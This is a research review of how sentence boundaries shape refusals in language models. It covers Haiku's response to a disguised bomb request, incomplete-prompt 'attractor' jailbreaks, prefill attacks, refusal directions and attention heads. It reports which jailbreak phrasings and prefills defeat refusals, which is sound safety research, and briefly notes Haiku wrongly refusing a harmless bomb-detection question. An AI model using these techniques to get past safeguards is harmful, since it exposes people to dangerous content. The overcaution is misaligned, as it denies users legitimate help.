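One word later, Haiku is more likely to refuse. In about 30% of completions, it mentions chemicals or explosives in general instead of naming an ingredient, and adds that it will not give instructions about them. This refusal is a relative clause attached to a noun ("which I cannot..."), so Haiku can stop helping without leaving the sentence unfinished. Starting again with "I" right after "To make a bomb," would be much more awkward, which may be why Haiku does it less often.

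Once Haiku has begun to name the first ingredient, it is very likely to keep listing ingredients until it ends the clause or sentence. The researchers found this by examining every plausible alternative token at each position by hand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the probability of continuing the list at four successive points, which is above 99% at three of them and above 99.9% at the other. Multiplied together, these figures put the chance of leaving the list at any of the four points at about 3% at most, which is less than the chance of a refusal at the single comma before the list.

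These percentages alone don't show that grammar was holding back a refusal, because lists are predictable and a harmless recipe might well give similar numbers. According to a note in the paper's overview diagram, refusal features were promoting an end to the sentence so that a refusal could begin, but they failed because ending it there would have been ungrammatical. The note gives no measurements, so the stronger evidence is how quickly the probabilities changed once the sentence ended.

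### What changed at the full stop

After the full stop, "However" had a probability of 59%, and "I" and "But" had 12% each, for a total of 83%. This is only a rough estimate of the chance of a refusal, since some continuations from "But" or "However" might not be refusals, but it is far above the 5% at the comma.

In the graph for "However", features for harmful requests combine with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops and similar marks. The harmful-request features get their input from features for making a bomb, which are active on Haiku's own words, "To make a bomb". So Haiku refused in response to its own writing. The graph suggests that the tendency to refuse built up during the sentence and took effect when Haiku could start a new one. A full stop alone isn't enough to cause a refusal, because there was also one after the decoded word, and Haiku went on to comply.

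If this account is right, setting the "new sentence" features to zero should weaken the refusal. The researchers tried this in two ways. When they froze attention, Haiku still refused, but the probability of "I" rose from 12% to 81% and that of "However" fell to 7%. In the original graph, one group of refusal features promoted "I" and suppressed "However", so without the "new sentence" features, the blunter refusal beginning with "I" became the most likely.

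When the researchers let attention change along with the features, Haiku still complied and continued the instructions. Its most likely next token was "then", with a probability of 98%.

The difference comes from what attention depends on. A head's attention to an earlier token is based on a score, which Kamath and colleagues write in terms of the activations at both positions. If $x_q$ is the activation at the current token and $x_k$ the activation at the earlier one, the score is

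$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. Changing the features at the full stop changes $x_q$, and so it can change which earlier words the head reads from. Freezing attention blocks this effect. Since the refusal disappeared only when attention was free to change, the "new sentence" features must matter mainly through the heads. Their direct link to "However" in the graph helps to explain how Haiku worded the refusal, but not why it refused.

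Neither experiment shows which heads matter or what information they use. Perhaps certain heads respond to a full stop by retrieving information about harm from earlier in the answer, so the sentence boundary helps cause the refusal. Or perhaps setting the features to zero only hid the full stop from the rest of the model, and "Then" is a natural way to continue an unfinished sentence. In that case, the boundary may only make a refusal grammatical. Suppressing punctuation in the answer delayed the refusal, which is consistent with either explanation.

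The later method of Kamath and colleagues could help here, because it breaks each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They used it to study how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question. The original graphs showed only that the model had read the letter of the right option, while the new method showed that some heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct. Moving those features to a wrong option could change Haiku's answer. A similar analysis at the full stop could show whether the heads attend to signs of harm.

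Features that track sentence boundaries seem to be common. In another note in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten most frequently active features in Haiku's transcoder. They interpret one as marking possible ends of sentences or clauses, and another as marking places where a sentence is unlikely to end. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes similar features in Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller open model. Changing those features alters how the model continues an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The features probably reflect ordinary knowledge of grammar from pretraining.

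The same review reports that several groups have rebuilt attribution graphs for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. It also stresses that each graph traces a single prompt and does not reveal a general procedure. The claim that models track sentence boundaries is therefore fairly well supported, but the evidence connecting this to refusal in Haiku comes from one disguised request and tests on it. Testing whether refusal follows sentence boundaries more generally would require experiments with many prompts and other models.

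### When the answer opens with a refusal

The pressure to finish a sentence can also keep a refusal going, as it did when Qi and colleagues started base models' answers with "I cannot". Chen and Lindsey found an example in Haiku while looking for an unsuccessful jailbreak to compare with the successful one. They chose a request that spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters. They expected this mild disguise to make Haiku slightly more willing to comply, but it seemed to refuse even more readily than when asked directly.

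The graph also unexpectedly had no features specific to making a bomb. Features for the word "bomb" mostly led straight to features for harmful requests, and the word "make" had very little influence. If that was right, changing the verb should not affect the answer. The researchers replaced "make" with "detect", which turns the request into a harmless question about safety. Haiku still refused, saying that it does not provide advice about "creating explosives or weapons", although the new request did not ask how to make a bomb.

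Haiku would discuss bomb detection in other circumstances. It gave safety advice when the user wrote the word "bomb" normally, and answered in full when the user hid it in the acrostic.

Chen and Lindsey drew a graph to find out where the word "creating" came from. Haiku had already written "I do not provide", so the next words had to name something it doesn't provide. Features for bombs and features for refusing combined to promote a plausible forbidden activity, making bombs. Chen and Lindsey point out that grammatical coherence can help complete a refusal as well as a harmful answer.

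The researchers tested this by suppressing each group of features in turn. Without the features for saying "bomb", the sentence continued with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups", which Claude does refuse to do but is unrelated to bombs. Without the features for refusing, it continued with "bomb detection", which the user had asked about and Haiku doesn't normally refuse to discuss. The sentence was still a refusal because it already contained the words "I do not provide".

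Coherence within a sentence explains how Haiku completed its refusal, but not why it kept refusing afterwards. Haiku could have gone back to the question after the full stop, but it recommended contacting local law enforcement instead. In this example, a sentence boundary did not end a mistaken refusal, even though one had interrupted the harmful answer.

The graphs also don't explain why Haiku started to refuse. When the researchers traced the features for harmful requests backwards, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature to confirm this. They ask readers to treat these notes as preliminary.

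The example shows that the earlier explanation of the acrostic is incomplete. With the acrostic, Haiku seemed to need features for making a bomb before it would refuse, but it refused the spaced-out letters without them. So joining the topic to the request must be only one way to trigger a refusal, and the acrostic worked partly because it also avoided whatever made Haiku refuse the spaced-out letters.

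## Why refusal waits for the end of the sentence

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused straight after a full stop, but that was one answer to one disguised request. Kim and colleagues tested several open-weight models for the same delay, using 210 undisguised harmful questions. When given an unfinished harmful sentence, the models tended to complete it before refusing (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026).

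### Phrases that keep a sentence going

Kim and colleagues call the phrase that keeps a sentence from ending an attractor. It must also lead towards the harmful content that the question asks for, and it follows a comma that replaces the question mark. They split the model's output into three parts:

$$Y = Y_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, Y_{\text{term}} \,\|\, Y_{\text{post}}$$

$Y_{\text{term}}$ is the token that ends the sentence the user began, and the double bars join the parts. Suppose again that a model has learned to refuse cleaning advice, and that it completes a sentence about wine stains with "blot it and cover it with salt. I can't give cleaning advice." The words through "salt" are $Y_{\text{pre}}$, the full stop after it is $Y_{\text{term}}$, and the refusal is $Y_{\text{post}}$. The refusal distance is the number of tokens before the refusal starts, which is 8 here if each word and the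 full stop count as one token.

The paper sorts attractors into nine types by what they do. The table's last column shows what English grammar allows after each phrase, which is not part of that taxonomy but helps explain the delay.

| Type | What the phrase does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological | Announces a way of doing something | The rest of the clause |
| Instrumental | Introduces a tool or material | The name of the tool or material |
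| Attributive | Introduces a source | The name of the source |
| Structural | Labels the first step and ends in a colon | A new clause |
| Sequential | Opens a series ("First,") | A new clause |
| Illustrative | Opens an example ("For example,") | A new clause |
| Affirmative | Agrees to help ("Sure,") | A new clause |
| Hypothetical | Frames the answer as imaginary ("Hypothetically,") | A new clause |
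| Corrective | Signals a correction ("Actually,") | A new clause |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they derived these types from experience, not linguistic theory. They also represent each type with a single phrase, so a result for "corrective attractors" is a result only for the word "Actually".

### How often models complete harmful sentences

The 210 questions are split evenly among seven categories based on OpenAI's usage rules, including fraud, malware and physical harm. The researchers gave the models each question in several forms: complete, with only a comma at the end, and with each attractor. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, plus the Llama-3.1-8B base model.

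Incomplete prompts had a higher attack success rate than complete questions in every model. This comparison means little for the base model, which had a success rate of 0% on complete questions because it ended its output almost immediately.

Incomplete prompts succeeded more often than complete ones at all three harm-score thresholds. At a threshold of zero, the success rates were 38.4% for incomplete prompts and 26.4% for complete ones. At 0.5 they were 25.0% and 13.8%, and at 0.8 they were 17.5% and 9.2%. The gap shrank from 12.0 to 8.3 percentage points, but the ratio rose from about 1.5 to nearly 2.

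Incomplete prompts produced more harmful answers than complete ones under all three judges, although the rates varied. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the sequential attractor, the usual model judge rated 32.9% of answers to complete prompts and 63.3% of answers to incomplete ones as harmful. Human reviewers rated 24.8% and 47.1% as harmful, while OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5.7% and 18.1%. The model judge therefore seems to overcount, but both its ratings and the human ones show about twice as many harmful answers to incomplete prompts. Llama also gave more harmful answers to incomplete versions of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a public test set (75.1%, compared with 59.0% for the complete versions).

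Leaving a sentence unfinished did not always help the attacker. The methodological and structural attractors worked best, but the hypothetical and corrective ones led to fewer harmful answers than complete questions did. Kim and colleagues think an attractor works when a refusal would sound out of place after it. This is plausible, since a refusal can easily follow a corrective opening, as in "Actually, I can't help with that." They also suggest that a procedural format crowds out the model's internal representation of safety, though they did not measure this.

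The chat template mattered as well. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 32.9% of complete prompts and 57.9% of incomplete ones. With it, the rates were 16.7% and 18.2%, so the difference almost disappeared. We would expect this if the marker between the user's turn and the assistant's turn worked like a sentence boundary. But in Qwen3-4B, adding the template raised the rate from 24.3% to 42.4% for complete prompts and from 32.6% to 65.5% for incomplete ones, so the difference grew. The turn marker evidently doesn't interrupt a sentence in every model, and it is not clear why these two differ so much.

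### When the refusal comes

Kim and colleagues plot where refusals occur, and most come after the user's sentence has ended. An earlier workshop paper by Kim, Park and Choi (2025), *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, reports how often a harmful answer turns into a refusal. The table shows its results for the methodological attractor, with the last column calculated from the other two.

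| Model | Harmful, no refusal | Harmful, then a refusal | Share of harmful answers that turn into a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 4% | 26% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 12% | 30% | 71% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B-Instruct | 32% | 21% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 70% | 3% | 4% |

The base model almost never refused once it had started a harmful answer, so the late refusals in its instruction-tuned version must come mostly from later training. Among the tuned models, the newer Gemma and Qwen versions refused after most of their harmful answers. Gemma-3-4B-IT gave some harmful content in 30% of cases but did so without any refusal in only 4%, so counting only the 4% would make it seem to resist this attack well.

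In the workshop paper, Kim and colleagues make a stronger claim. They treat a sentence as expressing a concept and assume that the probability of switching to a refusal is approximately zero while a harmful concept is incomplete. This is a modeling assumption, not a measurement. It is too strict for Haiku, which sometimes switched to a refusal mid-sentence.

A refusal that comes after a sentence need not come *because* the sentence ended. Suppose that a model has a 0.2% chance of refusing at every token, whatever the punctuation. The chance that it finishes a 20-token sentence is

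$$0.998^{20} \approx 0.96$$

If the answer can run to 200 tokens, the model refuses at some point about 33% of the time. Around 88% of those refusals come after the first 20 tokens because most of the answer does too. A chart of these refusals would look much like evidence that the model waits for the end of the sentence. The sentence boundary has a real effect only if the chance of refusal jumps there.

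When Kim and colleagues told the models not to end the sentence, the refusal distance increased substantially. This is some evidence that refusal waits for the end of the sentence, because if refusals came at a steady rate, postponing the full stop should not have delayed them. However, the instruction to keep going might also discourage refusal directly, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

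### The logit gap

A jump of this kind would show up in the model's logits. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define a refusal-affirmation gap, which compares the model's raw scores for starting to refuse and starting to help. (Both worked at the security company Palo Alto Networks when they began the research.) If $h$ is the model's internal state after the text so far, the gap is

$$\Delta(h) = \ell_{\text{refusal}}(h) - \ell_{\text{affirm}}(h)$$

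where $\ell_{\text{refusal}}$ is the logit of a token that begins a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and $\ell_{\text{affirm}}$ is the logit of one that begins a helpful answer, such as "Certainly". Li and Liu define the gap at the first token of the answer, but the same subtraction works at any later token if the two options suit the context.

With only two options, the standard function that converts logits into probabilities gives

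$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

A gap of 3 logits against refusal ($\Delta = -3$) gives a refusal probability of about 5%, and a gap of 2 in favour gives about 88%. So a change of 5 logits at a full stop would be enough to turn a rare refusal into a likely one. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same change takes the model from never refusing to always refusing.

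Small chances of refusing at each token add up over a sentence, though. If the gap were 3 against refusal at each of 20 tokens, the model would finish the sentence only 38% of the time. For the model to finish it 96% of the time, the gap would have to be about 6.2 against refusal throughout, which gives a 0.2% chance of refusing at each token. If the gap then moved to 2 in favour of refusal at the full stop, the model would refuse during the sentence in about 4% of answers, refuse straight after it in 85%, and go on to a second harmful sentence in 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can be very likely to refuse and still nearly always complete the first sentence.

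Researchers had already used early-token probabilities as a sign of refusal. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a 2024 metric that adds up the probabilities of selected refusal tokens near the start of an answer. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) explains prefill attacks as a shift in first-token probabilities from refusal to compliance.

The gap predicts behaviour better in some models than in others. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) compared it with actual refusals on 100 prompts in each of four models. The paper reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The area was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.91 for Qwen3-4B, but 0.80 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and only 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Mistral, the gap predicted the first token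 well, but whether the answer became harmful depended on what the model wrote afterwards.

The size of the gap also depends on which tokens are chosen. With the full token lists, Li and Liu found an average gap of 12.7 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over 100 harmful prompts, and the gap favoured refusal on every prompt. With only three refusal tokens and three affirmative ones, the average fell to −0.3, and the gap favoured refusal on only 52% of the prompts. They advise against comparing gaps between models that divide text into tokens differently. For the same reason, the illustrative values of −3 and 2 don't correspond to a particular level of safety in any real model.

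### Scores at a full stop

Li and Liu report a pattern at sentence boundaries that they call a reward cliff. The score that falls is not the refusal-affirmation gap. For each token $t$, they subtract the logit it gets after a neutral greeting from the logit it gets in the current text:

$$\Delta r_{\text{tok}}(h, t) = \ell(h, t) - \ell(h_{\text{neu}}, t)$$

Here $h_{\text{neu}}$ is the internal state after the greeting. The paper uses the result as a stand-in for the reward that preference training would give the token, because earlier work linked reward to the logits of affirmative words.

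Across 50 harmful prompts, this score was lower at sentence boundaries than in the middle of a clause, by 4.9 logits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 9.5 in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It rose during each sentence and fell around the full stop, in a saw-tooth pattern. Li and Liu think safety training has the most influence at punctuation, while fluency dominates inside a clause.

The drop may have a more ordinary cause. Halfway through a clause, the earlier words narrow what can come next, so the next word gets a much higher logit than it would after an unrelated greeting. At the start of a new sentence, many words are possible, and each gains less from the context. A model with no safety training could therefore produce a saw-tooth too. The score also stays high at the boundary, with a median of about 16 logits compared with 21 in mid-clause. Li and Liu also scored attack wording attached to requests,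 not harmful answers that models had begun to write.

To rule out an effect of fluency alone, they scored the text with two separate reward models. One, trained on human safety judgements, rated text as about one point more harmful at boundaries than in mid-clause, a highly significant difference. The other, which rates general quality, showed no clear pattern ($p = 0.6$). This is better evidence that something related to safety changes at the end of a sentence. But a reward model only grades text, and a harmful statement may be easier for it to recognise once complete, so the scores do not show that a chat model becomes more likely to refuse there. The jump in refusal after Haiku's full stop is more direct evidence, although it comes from a single answer.

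### Training refusals into unfinished sentences

If models wait for the full stop because they have never learned to interrupt themselves, training might fix it. Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method they call abrupt refusal tuning. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training set had 1,000 incomplete harmful prompts, each paired with an immediate refusal. The prompts ended in a bare comma, the illustrative attractor or the methodological attractor.

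Among the attractors used in training, only the methodological one showed a clear fall in both attack success rate and refusal distance, while the others changed little. Kim and colleagues think the model learned to recognise a distinctive phrase, whereas "for example" is too common in harmless text to serve as a warning. Among the attractors left out of training, only the structural one improved much, and most of the rest got worse.

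They also conclude that the training failed to generalise to new harmful content, though the evidence for this is weaker. Their training and test questions came from different datasets, so every test involved new content. But they break the results down by attractor, not by topic, which makes it hard to tell how much of the failure came from unfamiliar subjects.

The tuned model improved more on complete prompts than on incomplete ones, although the training set contained only incomplete ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and the coherence the model learned in pretraining. The format of the training examples could also be responsible. Each example had separate fields for the instruction and the response, so a label separated the unfinished sentence from the refusal. Such examples may teach the model to begin a response with a refusal, which it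 could already do, rather than to break off mid-sentence.

The same approach made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner, but its text became less coherent and the attack success rate rose. That model usually avoids harm by reinterpreting a request safely, and the researchers suspect that forcing it to give a standard apology interfered with this. These results come from one training recipe and two small models, so they don't rule out better methods, such as training on harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through.

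### Termination and continuation neurons

Kim and colleagues then looked for individual neurons that affect when a sentence ends. They call a neuron a termination neuron if its activation is correlated with full stops, question marks and exclamation marks:

$$\text{Corr}\left(h_{l,n}(t),\ \mathbb{1}[y_t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{term}}]\right) \geq 0.25$$

where $h_{l,n}(t)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ at token $t$, and the second term is 1 if the token ends a sentence and 0 otherwise. It is not surprising that such neurons exist. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several internal features with labels such as "sentence-final periods", including one for full stops that come before a change of direction.

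To find continuation neurons, the researchers ran the models with an instruction to keep the sentence going and, separately, with an instruction to stop if the request was harmful. They selected neurons active near sentence endings under each instruction, then removed from the first set any that also appeared in the second. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, this reduced 444 neurons to 168.

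They tested the termination and continuation neurons by multiplying their activations by 0.25, 2 or 4 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-IT. Raising the factor for termination neurons from 0.25 to 2 produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers. At 4, refusals became less common and the models began to write unrelated text. Strengthening the continuation neurons increased the share of harmful answers. Deng and colleagues similarly moved models between refusal and continuation by scaling attention heads rather than neurons.

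The termination result fits the idea that a model refuses sooner if its sentence ends sooner. The continuation neurons are harder to interpret because one of the instructions used to find them mentions harmful requests, so the comparison could pick up neurons for caution or for following instructions as well as neurons for ending sentences.

A further test on XSTest suggests that this happened. Strengthening the continuation neurons made the model refuse fewer questions, both harmless and harmful. Weakening them to 0.25 increased refusals of harmful questions with little effect on harmless ones. XSTest uses ordinary prompts, so we would not expect the neurons to change the refusal rate there if they only kept unfinished sentences going. They seem to suppress refusal more broadly, and Kim and colleagues read the result the same way.

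The paper does not compare these neurons with an equal number of randomly chosen ones, and it acknowledges that it could not establish precise causal mechanisms. General ability changed little at moderate strengths. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, went from 0.428 to 0.426 when the continuation neurons were set to twice their normal strength, but fell to 0.355 at four times.

### Grammar, content or training data?

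A model might put off a refusal for at least three reasons. First, a clause such as "the best way is to" needs a grammatical ending, and "I can't help" isn't one. Second, once an answer has settled on a topic and started to help, a refusal contradicts what came before, even if it starts a new sentence. Third, a model will rarely begin a refusal mid-sentence if its training data contains few examples of this.

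Real models could be subject to all three, but taken alone, each makes different predictions about an answer that has already begun.

| The opening ends | Grammar alone | Content alone | Training data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mid-clause | Refusal is rare | Refusal is rare | Refusal is rare |
| After a colon | Refusal can start, since a full clause may follow | Refusal is rare if the colon introduces harmful material | Refusal is rare, since few refusals follow a colon |
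| After a full stop | Refusal can start freely | Refusal is still rare | Refusal is more likely than in mid-sentence, but less likely than at the start of an answer |

All the explanations predict few refusals mid-clause, so a high attack success rate there does not favour any of them. Their predictions differ after a colon or a full stop.

The structural attractor, one of the two most effective, ends in a colon. The models could have written "I can't help with that" immediately afterwards without breaking any rule of grammar. This is evidence that grammar isn't the only cause, but the attractor also introduces a list of steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the colon from that of the wording.

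"First," and "Actually," make a better comparison because both end in a comma and a complete refusal can grammatically follow either. Yet "First," raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 32.9% to 63.3%, while "Actually," gave lower rates than complete questions in the combined results. The obvious difference is in meaning, since "First," implies that instructions will follow and "Actually," suggests a change of mind. Wei and colleagues' "Hello!" experiment also showed that the wording of an opening matters.

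Grammar may still have some effect. Kim and colleagues report average harm scores for each attractor in two closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the three attractors that a new clause cannot directly follow average 0.085, compared with 0.061 for the other six. In GPT-4o, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.031 and 0.033. All the scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1, and nine phrases are too few for a firm conclusion.

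After a full stop, content alone predicts that the model will keep helping. This prediction fits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fairly well, since about 60% of its harmful answers to the methodological attractor never turned into refusals, but it fits Gemma-3-4B-IT badly. English grammar and the attractor were the same for both models, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

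Training data could also explain why models rarely refuse mid-sentence, even though English grammar offers several ways to do it. Under the judging rules in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the refusal in "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews" starts at "but". A model could add a clause like that to many unfinished harmful sentences.

Models usually refuse in complete sentences, however, and some repeat them almost word for word. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Llama-3.1-8B had its own stock sentence, while newer models varied their refusals more. Some training data makes the pattern even stricter. For one dataset, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had safety responses rewritten so that every refusal came at the very beginning, even if it had originally come later. A model that learns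 only from examples like these is unlikely to learn to write "but I cannot" in the middle of a harmful sentence.

But a boundary alone does not bring the refusal back. Haiku kept going after its first full stop, and some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, become *less* inclined to refuse at a much clearer boundary, the end of that thinking. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a classifier to estimate, from a model's activations at each token, how strongly the model leaned towards refusal. In models with poor safety scores, the estimate stayed high during the reasoning, about level with better-aligned models, then dropped sharply at the end. The better-aligned models showed little or no drop, and in some the estimate rose. When the researchers ended the reasoning early, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

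A cleaner test of the three explanations would word the same harmful answer so that it could stop mid-clause, at a colon or at a full stop, and measure the chance of refusal at each point. Harmless answers with the same punctuation would show how much of any change came from ordinary grammar. The measurements need not be difficult, since *Beyond Attack Success Rate Temporal Logit Observability for LLM Safety Failures* already tracks logits throughout an answer. A simple rule that uses those logits to stop the model early cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, with no false alarms on plain harmless questions.

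## What happens inside the model after a prefill

When a model completes a harmful sentence, attack success rates don't show whether it recognised the harm. Three papers from 2026 measured and altered the activations of open-weight models during prefill attacks. Their results leave little doubt that the models usually recognise the harm, but the papers give different explanations for why the models don't refuse.

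### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that one vector can turn refusal off or on. This is the refusal direction mentioned earlier, a difference between two average activations. To remove it, one subtracts from each activation $h$ the part that points along it, which *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) writes as

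$$\tilde{h} = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. Chat models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test set. With the direction removed at every layer and token, they refused far fewer. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

For ordinary requests, recognizing harm and deciding to refuse go together, so a direction computed by comparing harmful with harmless requests could represent either one or a mixture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by comparing activations at two positions in the prompt. Activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the template markers that follow it clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

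To test this causally, the researchers asked the model whether a request was harmful, so that "yes" meant acknowledging harm instead of agreeing to help. Adding the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction pushed the answer in opposite ways. In ordinary use, adding the harmfulness direction also led to refusals, as expected if recognising harm is one cause of refusal.

The template markers matter for prefills because a prefill comes right after them. When Zhao and colleagues left the markers out, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

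Later work suggests that more than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of such directions, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026). Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour.

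### One phrase in two places

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Deng and colleagues took a phrase that invites the model to continue and placed it either just before or just after the marker that closes the user's turn. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers on any of three datasets when the phrase came before the marker. When it came after, the attack succeeded 16% of the time on AdvBench, 26% on JailbreakBench and 58% on MaliciousInstruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave some harmful answers even with the phrase before the marker, but moving it after the marker raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on several datasets.

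Both models are old, and fixed rules did the scoring, on answers of at most 32 tokens.

The phrase ends with a comma, after which a new clause can begin. Some of the unmodified models' refusals started there with "I cannot fulfill your request", while other answers objected, beginning "it's important to note that". These examples show that a model can sometimes refuse before finishing a sentence, at least when the grammar allows it.

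### Safety heads and continuation heads

To find out which attention heads cause the difference, Deng and colleagues used path patching. This technique runs the model on two versions of a prompt and copies the activation of one component from one run into the other. If the output changes a lot, the component probably carries something that distinguishes the two versions. They define the effect of patching a head as

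$$E = D(R, J) - D(R, H)$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, $R$ is the distribution over next tokens when the phrase is in the user's turn and the model refuses, $J$ is the distribution under the jailbreak, and $H$ is the distribution after patching the head. They interpret a large positive value to mean that the patched head moves the model back towards refusing.

The formula doesn't fit the described procedure, which copies a head's activation from the jailbreak run into the refusing run. Copying a head with no influence would leave the refusing run unchanged, so the last term would be zero and the head would score very high. The interpretation makes sense if the activation is copied from the refusing run into the jailbreak run. This may be a mistake in the description, and the later experiments don't depend on it because they change the heads directly.

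Most heads had little effect. In Llama, the influential ones were mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. Deng and colleagues disabled each of the ten most influential heads under the jailbreak. They classed a head as a safety head if disabling it raised the attack success rate, and as a continuation head if disabling it lowered the rate. They then disabled or amplified up to three heads of each kind at once. The table shows the attack success rates for three heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

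| Change to three heads | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads disabled | 34.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads disabled | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Random heads disabled | 15.6% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads multiplied by 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads multiplied by 5 | 64.2% | 92.0% |

Some of this evidence is circular, because the researchers defined the two kinds of head by how disabling each one changes the success rate. Disabling several together should therefore move the rate in the same direction. The amplification results are more independent of that definition and show larger effects, but multiplying a head's output by five puts the model in a state it would never normally reach.

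At least 70% of the successful attacks still worked with three continuation heads disabled, so the tendency to continue must come largely from other parts of the model. We also don't know whether these heads promote continuation in general, because the experiments didn't include harmless unfinished text.

The safety heads seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether requests were harmful, using a task adapted from Zhao and colleagues. Llama recognised 89.0% of harmful requests normally, 51.5% with its safety heads disabled and 96.2% with them multiplied by five, so the heads appear to help it recognise harm. Qwen recognised 97.1% with its safety heads active or disabled, but only 44.6% with them multiplied by five. Deng and colleagues think the amplified heads made Qwen answer "no" because they promote refusal. That would explain the drop, but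 amplifying the heads so strongly might also have damaged Qwen's ability to answer. The harmless requests don't help tell these explanations apart, because Qwen answered "no" to all of them anyway.

A later version of the paper proposes a defence that amplifies both kinds of head and adjusts the output accordingly. At the best setting, it reduced the attack success rate against Llama to 11% on JailbreakBench and 10% on MaliciousInstruct, though the researchers chose that setting using the same two datasets.

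### A harm signal that the prefill cannot change

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) starts from the fact that a transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A prefill comes after the user's request, so it can't change the activations at the request's tokens. Any representation of harm there is identical with and without the attack.

Kwon, an independent researcher, tested four models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, using the prefill "Sure, here is". Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of harmful requests without the prefill and 3% with it. Phi-3-mini's refusal rate fell from 100% to 0%. In a sample of 50 longer answers from Qwen, 48 were not refusals, and a manual check found harmful content in 45 of them.

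Kwon trained a probe to read the harm representation. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations at the last token of the prompt as input. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its scores averaged 0.975 for requests that the model answered under attack, 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused without a prefill, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The similarity between the first two scores is not very informative, because nearly all the requests are in both groups.

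With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The probe's scores predicted which requests the model would refuse, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. Request length and the number of alarming words barely predicted refusals. So recognising harm still made a refusal more likely after a weak opening, but "Sure, here is" mostly overrode that effect.

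Alarming words had some effect on refusal without a prefill. Qwen refused 100% of harmful requests whether or not they contained words such as those for weapons and drugs. But it also refused 59% of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 8% of ordinary ones. (The two sets of harmless questions came from different sources, so the words may not explain the whole gap.)

### Which part of the answer controls refusal

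Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding the probe's harm direction to activations in the answer, over a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the direction throughout the window raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 3% to 41%. Adding it only in the first half worked just as well, at 42%, but adding it only in the second half gave 6%, even at double strength. Adding it at a single token at the start of the answer gave 9%.

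The first half consisted of the prefill and about seven generated tokens. In a follow-up test, Kwon changed activations only at the generated tokens, and the refusal rate stayed at or below 3%. The effect therefore depends on changing activations at the prefill. The weak result for the second half doesn't rule out refusal later on, because 18 generated tokens may not reach the end of the first sentence. Haiku's refusal came after the full stop, so it could have fallen outside such a window.

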